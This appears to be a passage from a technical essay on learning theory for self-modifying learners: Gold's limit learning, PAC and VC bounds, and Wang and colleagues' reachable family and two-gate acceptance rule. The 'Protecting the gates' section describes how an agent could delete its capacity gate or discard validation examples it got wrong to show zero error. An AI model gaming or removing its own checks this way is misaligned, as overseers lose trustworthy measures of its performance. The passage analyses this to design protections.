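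The first term is then the epiplexity of the data, and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model just gives both sides equal odds. The string 010101… has little of either.

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method takes the network's loss on each example when it first arrives, subtracts its loss on that example at the end of training, and adds up the differences. The method also works for a version of B that gives even odds on any pattern it hasn't seen. Each pattern adds one bit the first time it appears and nothing after that, so the total is 16 bits, the size of B's table.

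They tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and change according to a fixed rule about themselves and their two neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The three rules in the test have equally short descriptions but gave very different results:

| Rule | How training went | Structure learned | Unpredictable noise |
|---|---|---|---|
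| 15 | Quick success | Little | Little |
| 30 | No progress | Almost none | As much as possible |
| 54 | Slow, continued progress | Much | A moderate amount |

As measured by Kolmogorov complexity, all three results contain almost no information beyond the starting row. But an observer with limited computing time can learn a lot from data produced by a deterministic process, which fits the case of AlphaZero. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a related measure, predictive V-information, under which computation can also make information usable.

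The mathematical support is weaker than these experiments might suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator can greatly increase time-bounded entropy, but the added information is noise. They prove only that structure, measured as epiplexity, grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size in some families of data, which they call "very modest". This result also assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

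Higher epiplexity also does not always go with greater ability. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly, while others worked through the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computing, the models that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. These models had probably learned the short rule and applied it step by step, so they no longer needed a large stock of patterns.

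Epiplexity also depends on the data and a time limit, not on the method of learning. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls it a static quantity, independent of how learning takes place. Machine A could see a million examples of a function that isn't a threshold function and never learn it, although a short program might predict every label.

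## Bounding what the system can learn with unlimited data and time

Machine A's weights can represent only 1,882 functions, so it never learns any other function, however many examples it sees. A learner that can write any program can represent every computable function, but it can still fail because it also has to pick the right program from the data. For every computable learner, there are computable functions that it never learns, even with unlimited examples, memory and time.

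### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold's 1967 model, which Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) survey in *Learning Recursive Functions*, treats learning as an endless process. The target is a computable function f that gives a whole number for every whole number. The learner receives f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and after each value it guesses a program for f. It identifies f in the limit if, after any finite number of changes, it settles permanently on one program that computes f.

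*Strong Separation of Learning Classes* (Case, Chen and Jain, 2007) uses Ex (for "explain") to mean the collection of every class of functions that a single computable learner can identify in this way. The class of polynomials with whole-number coefficients is in Ex because a learner can guess the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the data so far. If the values are 1, 2, 5, 10, …, it guesses 1, then x + 1, then x² + 1, and never changes its guess after that.

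A similar method, learning by enumeration, works for any class of functions if an algorithm can list programs for all the functions in the class and every program on the list halts on every input. The learner always guesses the first program that agrees with the data so far. Each wrong program ahead of the right one eventually gives a wrong value, and the learner drops it for good.

No computable list of programs that always halt covers all computable functions. Given any such list, one can compute a new function by running the xth program on input x and adding 1 to its answer. This function differs from the xth program on input x, so no program on the list computes it. A computable list of all programs exists, but some of them run forever on some inputs, and the learner can't always tell whether a program will run forever or is just slow.

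### A function on which the learner never settles

Other methods can't solve the problem either. As Case and colleagues put it, no single machine, "however clever", identifies every computable function. To prove this, suppose that a computable learner M does. One can then build a function on which M never settles, starting with the single value 0:

1. Run M on the values so far and note its guess, g.
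2. Consider two ways to continue: with zeros forever, or with a 1 and then zeros forever. Run M on longer and longer pieces of both until it guesses something other than g.
3. Add that piece to the values so far and return to step 1.

The search in step 2 always ends. Both continuations give computable functions, so M must settle on a correct program for each. The functions differ, so their programs differ, and at least one is not g. The three steps are an algorithm, so the function they build is computable. But M changes its guess in every round and never settles, which contradicts the assumption.

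For example, suppose M always guesses that the values so far will be followed by only zeros. After the value 0, it guesses all zeros. Another 0 would not change this guess but a 1 would, so the construction adds a 1, and it does the same in every later round. The result is 0, 1, 1, 1, …, and M wrongly predicts a 0 each time. Another learner could easily identify this function, but the construction would produce a different function for that learner.

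### Self-modifying learners

The construction runs M as a whole, so it doesn't matter whether M rewrites itself. A self-modifying learner, together with its interpreter and starting state, is still one fixed map from data sequences to guesses. If that map is computable, there is a computable function that the learner never identifies. The argument assumes that the learner receives only the data. If an engineer rewrites the learner halfway through, the bound applies only to the larger system that includes the engineer, and only if that system is computable.

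A learner can still improve without end. Suppose M identifies every function that is zero from some point on. The three steps then compute a function that M fails to identify. A second learner could guess a program for this function as long as the data agree with it, and switch to M's guesses once they don't. It identifies everything that M does and one more function. The same steps give a function that the second learner fails to identify, which a third learner could add, and so on. But a system that worked through this series by rewriting itself would still be one computable learner, so it too would fail to identify some function.

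### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

Adding one function to a learner is safe because a program for that function always halts, so any disagreement with the data eventually appears. Combining learners for two infinite classes may be impossible. Blum and Blum (1975), in *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference*, proved this non-union theorem with two classes that are each easy to learn:

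- **Functions that are zero from some point on**, such as 3, 1, 4, 0, 0, 0, …. The learner guesses the values so far followed by zeros, and stops changing its guess after the last nonzero value.
- **Self-describing functions**, whose first value f(0) is the number of a program that computes f. The learner reads f(0), guesses that program and never changes its guess.

Self-describing functions are less rare than they sound. The fixed-point theorem lets a program obtain and use its own number. Zeugmann and Zilles use it to show that some program outputs its own number and then the values of any chosen computable function, such as the one that lists the primes.

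A small change to the three steps proves the non-union theorem. The steps test M only on sequences that end in zeros, so every search ends if M identifies the first class. The change is to start the sequence with the number of the program that carries out the construction, instead of with 0. The resulting function is self-describing, but M never settles on a program for it, so no computable learner can identify both classes.

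By the theorem, every computable rule for switching between the learners for the two classes fails on some function in one of them. For example, one rule is to guess program f(0) until it gives a wrong value and then switch to the learner for the first class. Suppose the data are 7, 0, 0, 0, …, and program 7 outputs 7 on input 0 but runs forever on input 1. Program 7 never gives a wrong value, so the learner never switches. If the learner instead switches after a time limit, it may abandon a correct program that is slow. If it returns to the program whenever an answer arrives, a slow program can make it switch back and forth forever.

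Machine C switches learners successfully. A's training rule makes at most 765 mistakes on any threshold function, so the thousandth mistake proves that the target is not a threshold function. If all 16 input patterns keep recurring, A's rule keeps making mistakes on any other function, so the switch is certain. C therefore settles on the right answers for all 65,536 functions. The union of the functions that A and B can learn is finite, and B could have learned all of them alone. With Blum and Blum's classes, no computable signal can reliably indicate when to switch, as the thousandth mistake does here.

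*Inductive Inference*, a collection of formalised proofs, covers six definitions of learning, and under each of them two learnable classes can have an unlearnable union. An AI agent that can load any learning algorithm from a library therefore can't necessarily learn everything that the algorithms can learn separately.

### Looser standards of success

Case and colleagues describe a looser standard than Ex, called Bc, which lets a learner change its guess forever, provided that all its guesses compute the target function f from some point on. More classes of functions are learnable under Bc than under Ex, but the class of all computable functions is still not among them. Allowing the final program to be wrong on a single input also makes more classes learnable, and so does each further error allowed.

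All computable functions become learnable if the guesses may keep changing and each may be wrong on any finite number of inputs. Case and colleagues credit this result to Harrington. One method is to make the nth guess a program that, on input x, gives each of the first n programs x steps to reproduce the data so far, then answers as the first program in the list that succeeded would. When x is large enough, every program that can reproduce the data has time to do so. So once the data rule out every wrong program listed before the right one, each guess is wrong on only finitely many inputs, though these could include every input that anyone will ever try.

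### Trial-and-error computation

A system that can revise its answers can also solve problems that ordinary computation cannot. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Gold, in which a computation can converge on an answer without halting. In the same year, Hilary Putnam described the yes-or-no questions that a machine can answer this way and called them trial-and-error predicates.

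A machine can decide in the limit whether a program P halts. It first answers "no", then runs P and changes its answer to "yes" if P stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right, although no ordinary program can decide this question for every P. A machine can also find the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) in the limit. It takes the length of a program that contains x as its first estimate, runs all shorter programs side by side, and lowers the estimate whenever a program shorter than the current estimate prints x. *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (Schubert, 1974) applies repeated limits of this kind to the search for minimal programs.

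The machine that answers the halting question has a fixed program of a few lines, so this extra power does not come from self-modification.

The main objection to trial-and-error computation is that nobody can tell in general when the answer is final. Suppose the question is whether a program P halts, and P has run for a trillion steps without halting. The current answer, "no", may be right, or P may halt at the next step. If an algorithm could calculate how long to wait for the last change, then waiting that long and reading the answer would be an ordinary computation. Trial and error is therefore more powerful only on questions where no algorithm can calculate this waiting time.

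The same objection applies to learning. Machine B has certainly settled once it has seen all 16 patterns, but there is generally no way to tell when a learner in Gold's model has made its last change. A theorem about the limit therefore gives no assurance to a user who has to act on today's guess. In the model's defence, we can't tell when a scientific theory is final either, and Case and colleagues note that several researchers interpret the model as an account of how science finds explanations.

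### Suppes's register learner

A theorem by Suppes (1989), in *Current Directions in Mathematical Learning Theory*, seems at first to contradict Gold's. Suppes's learner writes programs for a register machine, which stores strings of symbols in registers. A program can add a symbol to the right-hand end of a string, delete one from the left, or jump to another line if a string begins with a given symbol. The learner's task is to decide whether objects belong to some category, such as triangles. A trial runs as follows:

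1. The learner receives an object's features, coded as strings.
2. If its long-term memory contains a program, it runs that program. Otherwise it writes a new one at random, line by line, with a fixed chance of stopping after each line.
3. The program's result gives the answer "yes" or "no".
4. If the answer is right, the learner stores the program. If it is wrong, the learner erases the program, including any stored copy.

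Suppes proved that a learner of this kind learns a two-valued function with probability one over unlimited trials exactly when the function is partial recursive, meaning that some program computes it wherever it is defined. His proof starts from a program p that computes the function. If the learner has stored a wrong program, it will eventually meet an object that the program misclassifies, and it will then erase the program. Each time it writes a new one, it has the same positive chance of writing p, so it will eventually write p. Although the learner writes complete programs, it is a learning algorithm because its rules for writing and erasing them never change.

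Suppes accepts that such learning would be very slow. In his example of a child who learns to recognise triangles, one register contains a symbol for each side and another gives the size. A correct program uses three lines to delete three symbols from the first register, then checks whether anything remains. If the learner picks each register half the time, chooses to delete one time in three, and stops after a line one time in four, its chance of writing those three lines is 1 in 1,536, although other programs would also work. In another example, four possible instructions and a limit of ten lines allow about 1.4 million programs. Suppes proposes dividing learning into a hierarchy of small tasks, so that the learner can reuse concepts it already has.

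The proof also has a gap, because it shows that the learner will find p but not that the learner will keep it. Suppes gives every jump instruction a fixed chance of halting the program, since a program that runs forever could otherwise trap the learner. After a random halt, the learner guesses the answer. This rule applies to stored programs too, so a wrong guess can erase a correct program. If random halts interrupt one trial in 100 and half the guesses are wrong, the learner will erase a correct program about once every 200 trials.

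Even without this gap, the two theorems would be about different problems. Suppes's definitions apply to each function individually, and a learner can trivially identify any single function by always guessing a program that computes it. Gold's theorem concerns one learner that must identify every computable function.

### Evidence about how a computation runs

Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, examine what a learner could do with more evidence than inputs and outputs. They first show that a known limit on a program's running time makes learning possible even without extra evidence. For example, a single learner can identify every function computable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. The learner doesn't need to know the constant or the power in advance.

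A rough time bound for each example removes the need for a known limit on the whole class. Papazov and Flammarion imagine a robot that types an input into a terminal and times the wait for an answer. The time gives an upper bound on the number of computing steps, up to an unknown constant factor. With such bounds a learner can identify every computable function, as follows:

1. Set an allowance C to 1.
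2. Run the first C programs on every input seen so far, giving each program C times the reported time bound.
3. Guess the first program that gives every right answer in time. If there is none, raise C by one and return to step 2.
4. When a new example arrives, repeat step 2 with the current C.

Suppose the reported bound for an input is 50 steps and C is 3. The learner rejects any program that hasn't answered within 150 steps. It may reject a correct program because C is still too small. Once C is large enough that the candidates include a correct program and the time limit lets it finish, that program passes every test, so C eventually stops rising. The learner then has only finitely many programs left to choose from, and each wrong one eventually fails on some example.

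The learner can also succeed if it sees each symbol that a Turing machine reads or writes and each move it makes on the tape, but not the machine's internal states. Papazov and Flammarion compare this to a student who watches a teacher write on a blackboard. The part the learner can't see is a finite-state transducer, which turns each symbol read into a symbol to write and a move. A transducer always produces an output, so the learner can test candidates one by one without any test running forever.

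The following table shows which additions make all computable functions learnable in Gold's sense:

| What the learner has besides inputs and outputs | All computable functions learnable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | A program that hasn't answered may be slow or stuck |
| The ability to rewrite its own rule | No | The whole system is still one computable learner |
| A known time limit for the class | Only those within the limit | The learner can reject programs that exceed it |
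| A rough time bound for each example | Yes | The learner can reject programs that take too long |
| Every step on the tape | Yes | Every candidate transducer responds |
| An oracle for the halting problem | Yes | The learner can ask whether a program will answer |

The additions that work all give the learner a way to reject a program that never produces an output. More examples of inputs and outputs can't do this, because they don't show how long to wait. For machines other than Turing machines, Papazov and Flammarion also assume that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computer with a limited slowdown.

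These learners would be far too slow to use because they may have to test a large share of the possible Turing machines. The number of machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of internal states. Ten states and three tape symbols already allow 90³⁰, or more than 10⁵⁸, possible instruction tables.

No algorithm can calculate in advance how much data a learner will need. Papazov and Flammarion prove this with pairs of machines that differ only in their final output. Given an input of length n, both machines simulate some program P for n steps. If P halts within that time, one machine outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Otherwise both stop in the same way. A learner that watches every step can't tell the two machines apart until it sees an input long enough for P to halt. If an algorithm could calculate how much data the learner needs, one could decide whether P ever halts by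 comparing the machines on all inputs up to that size. The result holds even for machines whose running time is proportional to the input's length. The proof concerns the total length of the examples, and they leave open whether a few long examples could be enough.

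## Bounding how much data the system needs

Gold's model sets no limit on how many examples a learner may need. For machines A, B and C, a short formula gives a number that is always enough, because these machines choose from a finite set of functions and the formula allows a small error and a small chance of failure. The same kind of calculation shows when self-modification makes a system need more examples.

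### Probably approximately correct learning

In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a standard of success now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives m independent examples from an unchanging source and chooses a prediction rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's true error (its chance of a wrong answer on a new example) must be at most ε. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, some number of examples is enough whatever the source. The guarantee is therefore distribution-free, unlike the mutual-information bound.

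Suppose that the class H is finite and contains a correct rule, and that the learner picks a rule that fits all its examples. It then has enough examples if

m ≥ ln(|H| ÷ δ) ÷ ε

A rule with a true error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

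For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. A can represent 1,882 functions, according to OEIS, so it needs at most ln(1,882 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.1 = 105.4 examples, which rounds up to 106. B can represent 65,536 functions, so the same formula gives 140.9, which rounds up to 141. B fits its examples after one pass. A may have to go through them repeatedly, but it will fit them all after at most 765 mistakes.

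B has 35 times as many functions but needs only a third more examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of functions. The difference is much larger with nine inputs, where a perceptron needs 426 examples and a table needs 3,579. For many sources, B needs fewer than 141 examples. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, 59 are enough, since B's error can exceed 0.1 only if it has missed at least two patterns. The figure of 141 also covers sources in which some patterns are rare.

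A's 106 examples are enough only if the target is a threshold function. Suppose x₃ and x₄ are always off, the other two inputs are on or off with equal probability, and the target is 1 only when exactly one of them is on. The best threshold function is wrong on one of the four patterns, so A's error never falls below 25 per cent.

When no rule in the class is always right, a learner can still aim for an error within ε of the best rule's. It does this by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on its examples, and it has enough examples if

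m ≥ 2 ln(2|H| ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

This gives 2,246 examples for A's functions and 2,956 for B's. When labels contain errors, neither system's training rule reliably finds the best-fitting function, because A's weights keep changing and B stores only the latest label for each pattern.

### VC dimension

These formulas are no use for an infinite class, such as the class of perceptrons with real-valued weights and inputs. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, applies to both finite and infinite classes. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

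B has a VC dimension of 16, because its table can hold any labels for the 16 patterns. A's VC dimension is 5. A can give any labels to the pattern with all inputs off and the four patterns with exactly one input on. The constant weight w₀ determines the label of the all-off pattern, and each of the other weights can then move the sum for its own pattern to either side of zero.

A can't do the same for any six patterns. Write each pattern as a list of five numbers, a constant 1 followed by the four inputs. For any six such lists z₁ to z₆, there are numbers c₁ to c₆, not all zero, for which

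c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c₆z₆ = 0

The constant 1s make the c's add up to zero, so at least one c is positive. Suppose A answers 1 to every pattern with a positive c and 0 to the rest. Multiplying each pattern's weighted sum by its c then gives at least one positive number and no negative ones, so the total is above zero. But the equation makes the total zero, so A can't give these answers.

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, but for small classes the standard formulas give much higher figures than counting does. One such formula, (8d ÷ ε) × log₂(13 ÷ ε), where d is the VC dimension, gives 2,809 examples for A and 8,989 for B.

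### What to charge C for

C starts with A's 1,882 functions and can move to B's 65,536. Suppose it goes through its examples repeatedly until it gets them all right. If the target is a threshold function, C never makes the thousandth mistake that would cause it to replace its readout, so 106 examples are enough. If the target could be any function, C may replace its readout, and the guarantee requires 141 examples. Likewise, the VC dimension to use for C is 5 if the target is a threshold function and 16 if it could be any function.

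The calculation must include every function that the data could lead C to choose. Counting only the functions in the class where a system ends up can give far too low an estimate of the data it needs. For example, one can describe B as a self-modifying system that writes one of 65,536 fixed rules into its program. Each rule is then a class of its own, with a VC dimension of zero, and the formula for a class with one function gives only 30 examples. After 30 examples drawn from 16 equally likely patterns, B has still not seen an average of 2.3 patterns.

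### The reachable family

Wang and colleagues apply this reasoning to self-modifying agents in general. Changes to the five parts of the agent's state affect the available functions in different ways:

| What the agent changes | Example | Effect on the available functions |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | A new optimiser | None, unless the new setting also changes the class |
| Representation | A higher polynomial degree | Changes the class directly |
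| Architecture | More layers or a new tool router | Changes what the network or agent can express |
| Substrate | A machine with less memory | None, unless it changes what is computable or enlarges the class |
| Scheduler | A new rule for accepting edits | Limits which classes the agent can enter |

The reachable family is the union of all hypothesis classes the agent can enter under its own rule for accepting changes. Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that self-modification preserves distribution-free PAC learnability if and only if this family has bounded VC dimension.

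To prove that a bound is sufficient, suppose every reachable class lies within one family whose VC dimension is at most K. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out logarithmic factors, the error of every rule in the family on m training examples is within

c√((K + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m)

of its true error, where c is a constant. The agent chooses the rule with the lowest training error in its current class, so its true error is at most twice this margin above that of the best rule in the class. The margin holds for the whole family at once, so it doesn't matter which class the data led the agent to enter. A number of examples proportional to (K + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε² is therefore enough.

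A bound on the VC dimension of the reachable classes is necessary, because without one, no fixed number of examples is always enough. For any number m, some reachable class would have a VC dimension of at least 2m, so it could label some set of 2m inputs in every possible way. Suppose these inputs are equally likely and each label is chosen by a coin flip. After m examples, the agent has seen at most half of the inputs and can only guess the labels of the rest. Its expected error is therefore at least 25 per cent, although some rule in the class gets every label right.

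The formal statement limits the VC dimension of each reachable class. This is weaker than limiting the VC dimension of their union, as B's 65,536 one-function classes show. The revised paper by Wang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) addresses this by assuming that one fixed family of limited capacity contains all the classes. The theorem needs this assumption, which is mild for an agent that chooses from a finite set of N classes because the choice adds only about log N to the capacity.

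### An agent that keeps raising the degree

In Wang and colleagues' worked example, each input is a number between −1 and 1, and the answer depends on the sign of a polynomial of degree d. Such a polynomial can change sign at most d times. Polynomials of degree d can therefore give any labels to d + 1 points, but not alternating labels to d + 2, so the VC dimension is d + 1. The agent picks the optimiser with the highest utility, then raises d by one if that increases its utility further.

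Suppose the agent has 20 examples, and a coin flip decided each label. At degree 19 it can fit all of them, but its error on new inputs is still 50 per cent. Whether it stops there depends on its utility function. Wang and colleagues use functions such as

u = α × (1 − training error) + β × g(VC dimension)

where α and β are positive and g always increases. The last term rewards capacity for its own sake, so the agent gains utility from degree 20, degree 21 and so on without end. They prove that this happens under every utility function of the kind they call reasonable, provided that some available edit always raises the VC dimension and lets the agent fit its current data. But their definition of "reasonable" includes the reward for capacity.

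The runaway growth depends on this strong assumption. Without the reward, the agent would stop at degree 19 at the latest, because its training error could not fall any further, but it could still overfit badly. The degree can rise with the number of examples, so no fixed limit on the VC dimension holds for all sample sizes.

A learner with a large class of functions can still succeed. If it had all of B's functions but chose a threshold function whenever one fit the examples, it would need only 106 examples for a threshold target. Unbounded capacity rules out a guarantee over the whole family, but whether the agent can still learn its original task depends on how it chooses among the rules that fit.

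### Changing only the training rule

Changing the update rule does not change the hypothesis class, so no optimiser can make a class with infinite VC dimension PAC learnable. If the VC dimension is finite, the PAC guarantee still holds as long as the new optimiser finds the hypothesis that best fits the training data.

For optimisers that don't, Wang and colleagues give another bound. Training usually changes the weights in small steps, with a step size η that may vary. The bound limits the average gap between true and training error to

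(C ÷ m) × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

for some constant C that depends on the problem, so an agent can control overfitting by capping the sum of its step sizes. In their experiment the cap was 2.5 and the step size started at 0.01. If the step size had stayed there, training would have stopped after 250 updates, while the uncapped agent made 50,000 and had a larger gap.

The proof compares two training runs that differ in one example and tracks how far their weights drift apart. It wrongly divides by m a growth factor that applies to almost every step. The result still holds for convex losses, such as the logistic loss in the experiment, because small enough steps on shared examples don't push the two runs apart. The proof does not establish the result for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex.

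### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a test that keeps the reachable family within bounds. The agent sets aside validation examples that it doesn't train on, and accepts a change only if it passes both of these gates:

- **Validation gate:** new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε_V + τ)
- **Capacity gate:** the new class lies inside a family G, chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K

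Here τ is the required improvement, and ε_V is a margin of error wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ_V, every rule in G has a validation error within ε_V of its true error. When this holds, the new rule's true error is at most its validation error plus ε_V, and the old rule's is at least its validation error minus ε_V. The two margins total 2ε_V, so if validation error falls by at least τ + 2ε_V, true error falls by at least τ.

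For example, let G be the 65,536 functions of four binary inputs, with δ_V = 0.05 and τ = 0.01. With 10,000 validation examples, ε_V is 0.027, so the agent accepts a change only if it cuts validation error by at least 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the cut must be at least 18.2 points. The margin covers every rule in G, so the agent can test any number of changes on the same examples, provided it chose G in advance.

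Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so the number of accepted changes is at most

(R₀ − R*) ÷ τ

where R₀ is the true error at the start and R* is the lowest true error in G. If these are 30 and 10 per cent, the agent can accept at most 20 changes. The validation gate implies a stricter limit in this case. Every accepted change cuts validation error by at least 6.4 points, so an agent that starts with a validation error of 30 per cent can accept no more than four. It will also reject many real improvements, including any number of changes that would each cut the error by two points.

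Wang and colleagues also claim that the agent's final error will be close to the lowest of any rule in G, but their proof supports only a comparison with the best rule in the class where the agent stops. Suppose G contains all 65,536 functions, but nobody proposes replacing the weighted sum. The gates can reject bad changes but can't make the agent find good ones, so on the task where exactly one of two inputs must be on, the agent's error stays at 25 per cent or more, although G contains a rule with no error.

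### Choosing a cap in practice

Wang and colleagues suggest setting the cap K to a constant times the square root of the number of training examples. They estimate the capacity of common neural networks with W weights as a constant times W log W. If both constants were 1, a network with a million weights would need about 190 trillion examples to pass the capacity gate. Networks of that size often generalise well from far less data, so a cap this strict would exclude many useful systems.

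They reply that one oversized model may do well, but an agent that expands its capacity over hundreds of edits builds up risk. Their evidence is an experiment with polynomials, using 150 training and 60 validation examples. They flipped 35 per cent of the labels at random, so no rule could expect a test error below 35 per cent. An agent with both gates ended with an error of 35.0 per cent, and one that accepted expansions freely ended with 40.9 per cent.

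The settings make it doubtful that the capacity gate produced this difference. The highest degree was 30 and the cap was 31, which is the VC dimension of one-variable polynomials of degree 30. If the experiment measured capacity this way, the cap excluded none of the polynomials, and the validation gate produced the whole difference. The experiment also doesn't test the claim about neural networks.

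Capping each kind of change separately isn't enough, because changes can multiply each other's effects. A linear rule with four real-valued inputs has a VC dimension of 5. Raising the number of inputs to ten gives 11, and adding the squares and pairwise products of the original four gives 15. Using ten inputs with all their squares and pairwise products gives 66. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend one cap for the whole system, but note that nobody yet has a good way to estimate the capacity of complex combinations of models and tools.

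### Protecting the gates

The guarantee assumes that the agent always applies the gates as stated. An edit that only deleted the capacity gate would fail the validation gate because it wouldn't lower the error, but an edit that also improved the readout would pass both gates. Nothing would then limit the classes the agent could enter. The gates must therefore belong to the fixed part of the system, or the agent must reject every edit that changes them.

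The validation examples need the same protection. An agent that could discard the examples it got wrong would reduce its validation error to zero without learning anything. Wang and colleagues require training and validation examples to be drawn independently from the same source, and warn that the guarantees may fail if the agent selects examples by their labels without correcting for the selection.

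### Changing the underlying machine

Moving a learner to an equivalent machine doesn't change how many examples it needs, because the simulated learner outputs the same function from the same examples. Even a machine more powerful than a Turing machine would make no difference unless it gave the learner new functions to choose from.

Wang and colleagues show that limiting a system to finite memory can make a learnable task unlearnable. Their example is finding a cut-off k, where the right answer is 1 for every whole number above k and 0 for the rest. The class of such functions is infinite but has a VC dimension of 1, so a Turing machine can learn it easily. They prove that a machine with finite memory can't by finding two training samples that leave it in the same state but require different cut-offs.

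A shorter argument also works. A machine with N states can finish training with at most N different rules. Each whole number has a list of the answers these rules give for it. At most 2ᴺ lists are possible, so among any 2ᴺ + 1 numbers, two have the same list. If these two numbers are equally likely and the cut-off lies between them, their correct answers differ, but every rule gives them the same answer. The machine is therefore wrong half the time, however many examples it sees.

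The theorem depends on inputs of unlimited size. If no input is longer than 64 bits, a machine can learn the task by storing the largest number with the label 0, which takes 64 bits. Real computers also have finite memory, so the theorem matters in practice only when that memory is too small for the inputs the machine will receive.

### A classical theorem and a changing source

The link between PAC learnability and finite VC dimension was already known, and Wang and colleagues describe their work as applying classical theory to a new object. A self-modifying learner is still one fixed procedure, so the older theorem applies once we know which functions the procedure might choose. The new concept, the reachable family, identifies those functions and shows which self-modifications increase the amount of data needed.

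The assumption of an unchanging source is harder to satisfy. A coding agent that picks its own tasks influences the examples it will see, and an edit that helped with last month's tasks may not help with the next ones. The positive guarantee holds only until the source changes, and then the agent needs new validation examples. The negative half of the theorem still holds when the source can change, because if no number of examples is enough for every unchanging source, none can be enough when changing sources are also allowed.

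### Structural risk minimisation

PAC learning requires a single number of examples that is enough for every target in the class. NTUA's *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018), a set of lecture slides, defines a weaker standard in which the number may also depend on the rule the learner has to match. C already has such a guarantee, with 106 examples for a threshold function and 141 for any other function.

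The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) shows that a learner can meet this standard for some families with unbounded capacity. It is enough that one can number the classes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that within each class, given enough data, training errors come close to true errors for all rules at once. The method is structural risk minimisation. Each class gets a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Class n, with weight wₙ, receives the share wₙδ of the permitted chance of failure, and the learner chooses the rule with the lowest value of

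training error + margin for class n with m examples and failure chance wₙδ

Suppose the agent with 20 coin-flip labels gives degrees 0, 1, 2 and upwards weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that δ is 0.05 and c is 1 in the margin formula above. A polynomial of degree 19 has no training error but a margin of 1.36. The better of the two constant rules is wrong on at most half the examples and has a margin of 0.48, so its training error and margin add up to at most 0.98. The agent will therefore not choose the polynomial of degree 19, even though the degree has no preset limit.

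This limits what "unlearnable" means in the theorem about reachable families, but doesn't contradict the theorem. An agent with unbounded capacity loses the guarantee that is the same for every target, but may keep one that depends on the target. Users don't know the target, so they can't use the weaker guarantee to work out in advance how many examples to collect. Some families don't have even the weaker guarantee. The class of all yes-or-no functions of the whole numbers, for example, lacks it because the class is too large to split into a numbered list of classes with finite VC dimensions.

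Programs do form a numbered list, so the method covers even an agent that can write any program. Give each program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, using a code that marks where programs end. If some program of L bits is always right, and the agent chooses the shortest program that fits its examples, it has enough examples when

m ≥ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

With the same error and confidence as before, a 1,000-bit program requires 6,962 examples and a million-bit program about 6.9 million. These figures don't include the computation needed to find the shortest program that fits the examples, and no algorithm can find that program in every case.

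## Bounding what a fixed training rule can learn in reasonable time

The formulas for sample size assume that the learner finds a rule that fits its examples, however long this takes. For neural networks, the search can take far too long. Finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, so no known method does it efficiently in every case (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021, *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*). In practice, people use a simple, fixed training rule that changes the weights a little at a time. A self-modifying system could replace this rule with any other learning algorithm. Whether the fixed rule is therefore weaker depends on details that people often leave out, such as how the training rounds its numbers.

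### Gradient descent

Training starts with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A step of gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

w' = w − η × gradient

Here η is the step size. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts w × x, the loss is half the squared error, and w starts at 1. For an example with x = 2 and a correct answer of 6, the model predicts 2 and the loss is 8. The gradient is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8, so a step with η = 0.1 raises w to 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88.

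Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the training examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent averages it over a small random batch, which may be a single example. Machine A's training rule is of this kind, with a batch of one and a step size of 1, if the loss is the distance by which the weighted sum falls on the wrong side of zero. (At exactly zero, one has to choose which slope to use.)

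### Learning from averages only

Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, describes a learner that never sees individual examples. It submits a yes-or-no question about a labelled example, along with a tolerance, and receives the probability that the answer is yes for a random example, to within that tolerance. For instance, it might ask whether x₃ and the label are both 1. If the true probability is 0.25 and the tolerance is 0.01, the reply can be any number from 0.24 to 0.26. An efficient learner in this model can make only polynomially many queries, and the tolerance can't be extremely small.

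Each entry of a gradient is also an average of values computed separately for each example. Training with large batches and coarse rounding therefore resembles a long series of statistical queries, one for each weight at each step.

Kearns designed the model to find learning methods that still work when some labels are wrong. He proved that any class of functions efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from examples with random label errors, even if almost half the labels are wrong. Nearly every class then known to be efficiently learnable was also learnable from statistical queries, with the notable exception of parity functions.

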